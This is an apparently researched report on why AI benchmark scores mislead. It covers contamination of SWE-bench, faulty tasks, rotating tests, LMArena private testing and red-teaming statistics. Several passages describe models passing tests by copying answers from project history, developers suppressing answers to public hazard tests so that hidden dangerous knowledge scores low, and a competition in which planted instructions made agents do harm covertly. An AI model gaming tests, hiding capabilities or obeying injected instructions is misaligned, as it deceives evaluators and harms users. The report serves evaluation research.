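Anthropic has tried to estimate how much memorization affects scores. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an AI auditor assigned each solution a probability that the model had memorized it. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models it was comparing. At its standard threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on Verified had been 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%), so memorization seems to explain only a minor part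 of it. But the auditor looked mainly for copied code and comments, so it would probably miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix and wrote different code. The comparison also measures only the gap between two models, so both scores could still be too high.

Older programming tests show a stronger association. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two of them, HumanEval and MBPP. The study found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between performance on the questions most similar to training data and on those least similar. Some of that gap might exist without any leak, because questions that resemble many others on the web may simply be easier.

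Developers now acknowledge the problem in their announcements. Ganhotra quotes footnotes from the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 launches that mention evidence of memorization beside the SWE-bench scores. Anthropic left another test, MMMU-Pro, out of the Mythos Preview system card because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination, according to *Section 6*, another page of the same notes.

### When faulty questions decide the order

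OpenAI's audit of Verified covered 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required some detail of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that the description left out. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three problems together, and the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

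The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test, which leaves about 83.6% with no known fault. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a model with no inside knowledge had almost no room left to improve, even if it was far better at programming than its predecessors.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which had longer tasks and fewer signs of contamination. No model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that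 200 were broken. A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

The best score on Pro is higher than the share of its tasks that are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The following table shows how many.

| | Verified | Pro, agents' review | Pro, engineers' review |
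|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share with no known fault | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Fewest faulty tasks passed at that score | 0 | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is being too easy to pass | not counted | 30 | 69 |

The last row matters because some "broken" tasks are too easy. Their tests check so little of what the description requires that an incomplete solution can pass. Even if the top model passed every one of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or remembered the original fix. It may also have copied answers from the project's recorded history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports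 that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro a few weeks earlier because some models were doing this.

The audit of Verified left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it was unlikely to find tasks that are too easy. If some of those 362 have lax tests, less than 83.6% of Verified is sound.

Faults of this kind do little harm while scores are low. If a model solves a third of the tasks, a few dozen impossible ones lower its score somewhat, but they lower its rivals' scores too. When scores are high, the faults can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model solves all 418 sound tasks on Verified and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 83.6%. Another solves only 90% of the sound tasks but has memorized the fixes for 50 of the faulty ones, and it scores 85.2%. The benchmark then separates models by memory at scores near 85%, although it separated them by programming skill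 at 30%. This is extremal Goodhart, as in the earlier example of the broken answer key, but in a real benchmark.

Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. Memorization could explain this, but a very good programmer might also guess some unstated requirements, and the engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks unfair.

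Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, the agent rose from 65 to 76 overall and overtook Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. Still, OpenAI's examples are convincing, and Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro before the audit appeared.

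### Why rankings survive and pass marks may not

Fixed tests stayed useful much longer than researchers once expected. The worry was that if thousands of people tuned their models to one public set of questions, the models would end up fitting its peculiarities. *train test split* (2025), a blog post, describes how Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. They built a new test set by following the original procedure and ran years' worth of published models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder photographs rather than years of tuning.

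Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their progress on one set of data, which produced a public ranking, while a second set, used only once, decided the winner. If repeated checking had done much harm, scores on the two sets should have diverged, but the study found little evidence of this.

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both the Kaggle study and the work on practising before a test, accepts the usual complaints about gaming but points out that benchmarks still drove a decade of real progress. Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. The strongest example is ImageNot, a dataset made to resemble ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main designs of the ImageNet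 era on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt does not think this reassurance extends to current language models. They train on the web, so testers don't know what the models have already seen, and a worse model may have trained more for the test. Many rankings also combine scores from many tasks, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before the test, as described above. According to a headline summary in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

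The two eras differ a little less than they seem to, because the average tau of 0.52 measures agreement between different tests, whereas Recht and colleagues compared two versions of the same test. The work on halved and reselected questions showed that rankings of language models also look stable within a single test. This stability is only partly reassuring. If a whole test has leaked, any half of it has leaked too, so the leak can be revealed only by adding new questions, not by dropping old ones at random.

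Regulators often need a test to preserve the level of scores rather than the ranking, because a rule with a pass mark depends on the level. Suppose contamination added 8 points to every model's score in the software test example from the previous section. The ranking would stay the same, but about 14% of models would pass instead of just under 4%, and about 84% of those that passed would have less skill than the rule requires, up from 55%. Scores can also shift without cheating. When careful researchers tried to reproduce the ImageNet test, they got scores more than 10 points lower, so a pass mark set on one edition of a test may mean something quite different on the next.

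### The same model, tested differently

A score also depends on how someone runs the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines the sources of variation one by one and finds that the wording of the prompt matters little for a modern model on a simple test. With different prompts and settings, one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. With so few questions, that spread is no larger than chance would produce.

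The scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The largest differences came from the company hosting the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, based on Epoch AI's charts, that GLM-4.6, an open model, scored about 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and less than 40% with others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and for this comparison Epoch AI counted a failed request as a wrong answer after three retries, which it does not normally do in its published scores.

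A rule that names a test and a pass mark but no scaffold therefore leaves developers considerable freedom. A developer that tries several scaffolds and reports the best result is selecting among results, as in the earlier example of submitting the best of 20 versions. Some evidence suggests that developers don't abuse this freedom on simple tests. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own runs, and most matched closely. The same may not be true of agent tests, where there is more to adjust. A developer that wants a low score can also use a poor setup.

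### Tests that a developer wants to fail

If the questions on a fixed test of dangerous knowledge are public, a developer that wants a low score knows exactly what the model must appear not to know. It can use this to lower the score more precisely than it could with a poor setup.

Suppose 10,000 facts would be useful to someone making a weapon, and a model knows 8,000 of them. A public test asks about 200 of the facts, with four possible answers to each question. The model should score about 85%, counting lucky guesses. The developer then trains it to stop answering those 200 questions correctly. Its score drops to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, but it still knows about 7,840 of the facts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is metric manipulation, with the same causal mechanism as a leaked answer key, except that it lowers the score instead of raising it. The effect can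 also be much larger, because a leak can add only the few points a good model was missing, while suppression can remove nearly all its points above chance.

Developers can make a hazard test score misleading without intending to. A safety team might use the public questions to decide what to suppress, and stop when the score looks good. Routine data cleaning could have a similar effect. OpenAI advises developers to keep test material out of training data, which is sound practice for a test of skill. But if a developer removes only the documents that answer the questions on a hazard test, the score becomes reassuring even though the rest of the dangerous knowledge remains in the training data.

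The most relevant evidence comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided several thousand public multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, along with an unlearning method that brought scores close to chance while leaving general ability almost intact. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then recovered most of the hazardous capability in models treated this way by training them on ten unrelated examples, which means the models still had the knowledge despite their low scores. The unlearning method targeted whole subjects rather than a list of questions, and nobody was trying to evade a rule. The experiments show that the gap between score and knowledge can be very large, but not that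 a developer has exploited it.

Low scores can also be misleading when nobody has suppressed a model's abilities. Wang and Heckel tried their method on a test of clinical decisions. Untuned models did badly when tested directly, but after practice the models were about as accurate as human doctors. A model that fails an unfamiliar hazard test might likewise need only a little practice, which a malicious user with access to its weights could provide. Brief extra training before a hazard test would therefore help to expose both suppression and lack of practice, and new questions would help to expose suppression aimed at the old ones.

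### Which mechanism does the most damage

For tests of skill, the most likely main source of error is causal Goodhart, in the form of leaks and practice. Regressional error is always present, but it amounts to only a few points on a test of several hundred questions and stays about the same over time. Leaks and practice accumulate as long as the questions remain public, and experiments with practice suggest that they can add tens of points.

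Verified is arguably a case of extremal Goodhart instead, because its faulty tasks were present when OpenAI released it and would have made it useless for comparing the best models even without leaks. Good tests do tend to saturate quickly. A host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* puts the lifetime of most tests at months and that of very good ones at a year or two. But saturation alone is visible, because scores bunch together below the ceiling. With leaks, scores can keep rising past the point where they should have stopped, and each new record looks like progress. That is worse for a regulator, who would at least have reason to question a test whose scores had flattened. The two mechanisms also compound each other. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, because they had information about what the badly written tests required.

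The evidence supports this ranking only moderately well. On Ulurmak and Kurban's proposed scale, OpenAI's contamination probes are measurement symptoms. The experiments with practice are closer to interventions, but they used small models and checked the results against other tests, not useful work. The experiment with two copies of a model would be more convincing. It could use the SWE-bench projects as the suspect material and repairs to private code as the second task. Running it on a leading model would be expensive, but a developer could do it on a smaller scale.

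Almost all of this evidence also comes from tests that developers use to sell models. Adversarial effects should become more important when a legal duty depends on the result. They could well dominate on public hazard tests, because a developer can easily suppress a few hundred known answers. That last judgement is based on how the format works and on laboratory experiments, not on any developer's observed conduct.

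## Rotating and hidden test sets

Replacing a worn-out test once may not help for long, as the short life of SWE-bench Pro showed, so some maintainers continually replace their questions or never publish them. Both methods protect against leaks but do much less to prevent practice, the other main cause of inflated scores on fixed tests. They also make scores from different dates harder to compare.

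### How the designs work

Evaluators can keep a question out of a model's training data by writing it after the training has ended. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems newer than its training data. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models did far worse on problems from the contest site Codeforces when the problems were newer than the models' training data. On older problems, the models' success closely followed how often the problem appeared on GitHub.

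LiveBench applies the same idea to several subjects, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. Its 1,000 questions draw on recent competitions, news articles, research papers and datasets, and each has a definite right answer that a program can check. The maintainers plan to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to withhold the new questions for a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, still gives the same replacement rate.

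Only a sixth of LiveBench is therefore secret at any time. On this schedule, a model whose training data ends three months before the test could have seen about two of the six batches. It may also have seen the originals of some mathematics problems, which the maintainers take from competitions up to 11 months old, changing the wording and the order of the answers.

A maintainer can instead hide the whole pool and publish only scores, but the scores still reveal some information about the answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper about AI agents that take shortcuts, lists repeated testing on the same hidden set as a way for test information to reach a model without any question leaking. In an extreme case, a hidden test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant may submit any list of answers and learn its total score. The entrant submits 500 random lists, reverses every answer in those that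 score below half, and takes the majority answer to each question. The resulting list will be about 79% correct, although the entrant has never seen a question. Even 50 random lists are enough to reach about 60%. This is much slower for developers, who submit models rather than lists, but a developer that keeps whatever changes raise its hidden score is exploiting the same information. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this leak, but it doesn't protect the questions when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the developer every question.

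AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. MLCommons divides the prompts into a practice half and a secret half. From the practice half, developers can learn which hazards the test covers and what the prompts look like, but not how the secret prompts are worded. A model that does much better on the practice half has probably been fitted to those prompts. But if a developer has trained on prompts of the same general kind, both scores will rise and the gap will stay small.

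Adaptive testing gives each model only a small part of a large pool of questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates its estimate of a model's ability after every answer. It then picks the next question at random from the five most informative at that level, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an average of 41 questions gave an estimate close to that from all 5,600. A given question typically went to fewer than 12% of models, and two models shared 11% to 23% of their questions, depending on the benchmark. A leak from one session would therefore reveal little. But these figures come from a population of models with very different abilities. The leading models have similar abilities, so the system would probably give them many of the same hard questions, and those would leak first.

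On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. It has no question pool or answer key for a model to memorize, but developers can learn what visitors ask and what kinds of answer they like, and can train for both.

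### Practice survives rotation

New questions on a rotating test usually belong to familiar types. One LiveBench task is the zebra puzzle, in which the model has to work out from a list of clues which person in a line has which hobby or eats which food. Another is to correct common misspellings that the maintainers have inserted into recent research abstracts. Programs can produce such questions automatically, which makes monthly updates easy but also lets developers generate as many practice questions as they like.

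Developers can choose which kinds of task to train their models for. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines the related case of training on a benchmark's own datasets. It compares this to rigging an election in which the tasks are the voters, and the developer picks which tasks to train on, each of which requires resources. On LiveBench, reasoning is one of six equally weighted categories and consists of three tasks. Programs can generate the questions for two of them. If the three tasks also count equally, a gain of 30 points on each of those two would add 3.3 points to a model's overall score. In the 2024 results, that would have moved the August version of GPT-4o from eighth place to fourth.

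*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much training on tasks similar to those in a test affects the results. The researchers don't regard this as malpractice, since developers have good reasons to train models on the kinds of tasks people will give them. They compared 56 models on two popular tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. Models trained after November 2023 did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, but the lead vanished after the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks.

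They also tried to create such a lead by giving extra training to copies of older models and comparing the copies with the originals. The copies gained a lead about as large as the newer models' had been, and it disappeared again once both groups had practised.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
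| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Memorized questions could still have explained the newer models' lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no lead in the usual format, in which an evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. They moved ahead when the evaluator listed the four answers and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice. A rotating test would not have removed that advantage, because its new questions would also have been multiple choice.

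Two 2026 follow-ups, both described in the previous section, support the finding. Zhang and colleagues found that once models had practised equally, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores across 24 benchmarks, which suggests that much of what had looked like special talent was preparation. But Wang and Heckel found that the remedy is sensitive to the choice of practice material. When they trained one small model on different collections of worked problems, its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16%. With their own method, in which the model practises on the test's questions without the answers, accuracy varied by less than 1%. A standard that required practice before testing would therefore have to specify the material or the method.

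*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about later models. It estimated the best scores that developers can achieve with a given amount of computing. On four of six tests, the estimates hardly changed from one period to the next, but on hard mathematics they kept rising. Either better preparation for mathematics tests or better mathematics training in general could explain this rise. The paper found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated scores on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition that sets new problems every year. This is at least consistent with dated questions limiting contamination.

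Fresh questions should be more useful on a test of dangerous knowledge. In the earlier example of the 200 suppressed answers, a new random draw of 200 facts would raise the score from 25% back to about 84%. To keep the score low, the developer would have to suppress the whole subject, which is close to what the regulator wants, or train the model to fail any question that looks like part of the test.

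### Saturation in public and private tests

The largest study of how benchmarks age seems at first to show that secrecy is useless. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and gave each a saturation index between 0 and 1. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap. For a test of n questions:

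SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85% on a 500-question test, SE is 9.9 points, R is 0.51 and the saturation index is 0.77. A benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more counts as highly saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 met this threshold, and 14 of those reached 0.9 or more.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The ordinary formula for a standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. Dividing by n would give the test in the example an index of 0.003 and move it from the second-highest of five categories to the lowest. When they tried this on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same category.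 The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, so a test that is too hard for every model can get a high value.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap.

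Public and private benchmarks had similar levels of saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data doesn't appear to prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, with 95% confidence. Similar rates of saturation also wouldn't show that the private questions had leaked, because models that really improve will eventually reach the top of a test that has never leaked.

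Akhtar and colleagues still recommend refreshing tests, for example with rotating hidden subsets, and setting rules in advance for revising or retiring them. The recommendation makes sense, but they didn't test it. They treated each benchmark as unchanged since its release, so their data can't show whether the refreshed ones lasted longer.

### The cost in comparability

A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points on a 500-question test and 4 points on a 100-question test. If a model at that level takes two separate 100-question rounds, the difference between its scores has a standard error of 5.7 points, so its score could rise or fall by 11 points by chance. Comparisons within a round are more precise. Each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, which allows like-for-like comparisons, according to Epoch AI's page *LiveBench*.

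LiveBench reduces the random part of this problem by replacing its questions gradually. If a model scoring 80% gives the same answers to the questions that stay, only the new sixth can change its score. The change then has a standard error of 0.7 points if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. But the maintainers remove the easiest tasks. If a model got 95% of the outgoing questions right and gets 60% of the incoming ones right, its total will fall by almost six points in a month although its ability is the same. A fixed pass mark would therefore become stricter with every such update.

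Score equating is the conversion of results from different editions to a common scale. Its usual tool is item response theory, which gives every question its own curve. In the version that Li and colleagues use, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak model gets it right, for instance by guessing.

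In the simplest case, a is 1 and c is 0. If January's questions all have a difficulty of 0 and a model answers 73% of them correctly, its ability is 1. If the same model answers 50% of July's questions correctly, those questions have a difficulty of 1. A score of 50% in July therefore indicates the same ability as a score of 73% in January.

The conversion requires a link between the editions, such as a group of models that have taken both. This is easier with AI than with pupils, because a model with fixed weights learns nothing from taking a test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on this method. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they used one benchmark, WinoGrande, as the reference.

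Their method describes each model's ability with a single number, which they admit is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on a test involving images. Developers also withdraw old models, and a calibration based on old models may not suit new ones. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to later ones, the error in estimated ability was a third to a half larger than when they split the models at random.

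If a regulator combines several equated tests, near-copies can distort the result. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) equated scores from 148 benchmarks and then listed some of the benchmarks several times. With equal weights, models moved by 1.95 places on average. Giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions reduced this to 0.63. A developer could therefore benefit from getting several versions of the test its model does best on into an equally weighted list.

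The other way to link editions is with anchor items, which are questions that appear in more than one edition. Suppose July's test repeats some of January's questions, but developers have since trained on them. Typical models of ability 1 now get 88% of the anchors right instead of 73%, so their estimated ability rises to 2. They still get only 50% of the new questions right, so the estimated difficulty of those questions is also 2. A score of 50% on the new questions now counts as much as 88% did in January. Even a developer that never saw the anchors benefits, because the new questions are rated as too difficult for every model's score.

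Anchor questions therefore form a small fixed test inside the rotating one, and leaks from them do more damage because every converted score depends on them. Maintainers can replace anchors gradually, so that each edition reuses questions only from the one before, but small errors then accumulate. If each link between editions has an independent standard error of 2 points, a comparison across 12 links has a standard error of about 7 points. Maintainers should also check whether the anchors are getting easier faster than comparable new questions, which would suggest a leak.

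### Private submissions to LMArena

Live voting has provided unusually good evidence that developers test many versions of a model before publishing a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million contests and 243 models on LMArena, where developers could test unreleased models under anonymous names without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. The practice was common, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

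Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking. To find out how much private testing could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer could have published only the higher score.

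How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. The paper's simulations put the gain at about 50 points from testing 20 versions and about 100 points from testing only 10, which is hard to reconcile because testing more versions should bring a larger gain. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, and that the researchers chose the amount of variation arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference between them.

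LMArena is right about the simulation, but overlapping margins don't rule out an inflated score. Picking the luckier of two identical copies is enough to inflate a result, as in the earlier best-of-20 example. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure is smaller, presumably because 3,000 votes give a more precise score. Luck alone therefore seems to add roughly 10 to 20 points, enough to move a model up a few places in a crowded part of the ranking.

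Larger gains would have to come from real differences between versions. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if visitors' votes are a good guide to quality, but the Llama 4 case shows why they may not be. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it tested was customized to optimize for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly released version to the ranking, because the customized version's rating was not a reliable guide to the public one.

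Private testing also gives developers data to train on. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of examples. When they raised the share of LMArena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on LMArena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and LMArena's. But Goodhart's law implies that a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on LMArena data.

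Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, does neither. Developers may still test several versions, subject to capacity, and withdraw them, and Arena shares conversation data with them. Arena marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. This retest on fresh items corrects for luck, but it can't correct for a model tuned to visitors' tastes, because the new visitors will mostly have the same tastes.

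### Which mechanism remains

Once leaks are under control, causal Goodhart is probably the most damaging effect for these tests too, because models can be trained on the type of task. In the experiments, training models equally on the task type removed leads of 7 to 27 points. Most of those leads would have remained on fresh questions of the same type. The equivalent on LMArena is training models to suit visitors' tastes.

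Regressional error comes second, and it matters more here than on most fixed tests because the rounds are often smaller. On a 100-question round, the best of 20 equally good versions would score up to 7 or 8 points too high on average, which is as large as some of the effects of practice. A regulator can remove most of this error by requiring the developer to name one version in advance, or by testing the winner again on new questions. Neither measure works against practice, since a well-practised model will do well on the new questions too.

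Extremal effects should be weaker as long as maintainers keep replacing the easiest tasks. Faulty questions could bring them back, because a monthly schedule leaves little time for the kind of review that found many faults in SWE-bench Verified. This is a guess based on the workload, not on a measured error rate.

The evidence for a practice effect is also indirect, because the experiments used fixed public tests and mostly small models. The size of the effect on a rotating test of leading models is unknown. A developer could measure it with the two-copy experiment described earlier, using generated zebra puzzles as the practice material and LiveBench's next batch as the test.

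## Red-teaming

Red-teaming is hard to train for. Practice helps on a rotating test because the new questions resemble the old ones, but a red team can try something different when one approach fails, and it looks for inputs the developer didn't prepare for. This flexibility also makes the results hard to interpret, because they depend on who searched, for how long and under what conditions.

### What a search for failures can show

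Many red teams look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to help with something it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. A list of findings shows that such failures exist, but not how hard they are to find. Red teams therefore also report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts, or how much time or money it took to find the first serious failure. For example, the non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four leading models, and put it at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

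A test score describes typical behavior. A model that scores 80% on software repair will probably solve about 80% of similar tasks, and a buyer may be able to tolerate the failures. An attacker, however, chooses the input and may need only one success, so the average matters less than whether the attacker can find an input that works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly counts the model as passing one jailbreak evaluation only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attackers' n attempts.

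If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Resisting a very high percentage of attacks may therefore not be good enough. In another of OpenAI's evaluations, an automated attacker planted hostile instructions in material that Astra would read, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker with 1,000 would have an 88% chance.

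### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the team can rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. It can't rule out a rate just under 1%, and at that rate at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failed attempts.

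| Clean attempts | Highest success rate still possible | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

If none of the testers' attacks succeed, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of attempts. To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will, with no successes. People working by hand cannot make that many attempts for a product with millions of users, though automated attackers might.

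### Why real attempts are not independent

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They planted instructions in something an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent do harm without revealing it to the user. They succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

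For each model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, as they would if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. But the successes were clustered by scenario. About 60 of roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, all in 13 of the 37 scenarios, whereas 60 successes scattered at random would have reached about 30 scenarios. Participants could choose what to attack, so uneven effort probably accounts for some of the clustering, and some scenarios were probably much easier than others.

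Participants also reused ideas. One person submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When attempts reuse ideas, finding no successful attack is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. If 300 failed attempts are 10 ideas, each reworded 30 times, and rewording doesn't affect whether an idea works, the team has made only 10 independent attempts. The result is then compatible with 26% of such ideas working.

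The 63% figure also changes when attempts are related. Repeating one bad idea 100 times barely raises an attacker's chance of success, while an attacker who obtains a good idea will probably succeed within a few tries. In reruns of attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

For the same reason, a success rate at one budget is a poor guide to the rate at another. Gray Swan later collected 1,810 attacks from its competitions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's scenarios are all equally hard and attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in about 45% of scenarios. If Astra always fails in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others, the rate would still be 8.5% after 100 attempts. OpenAI's chart also includes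 budgets of 1 and 10 attempts, which helps distinguish the two cases.

### How long the first failure takes

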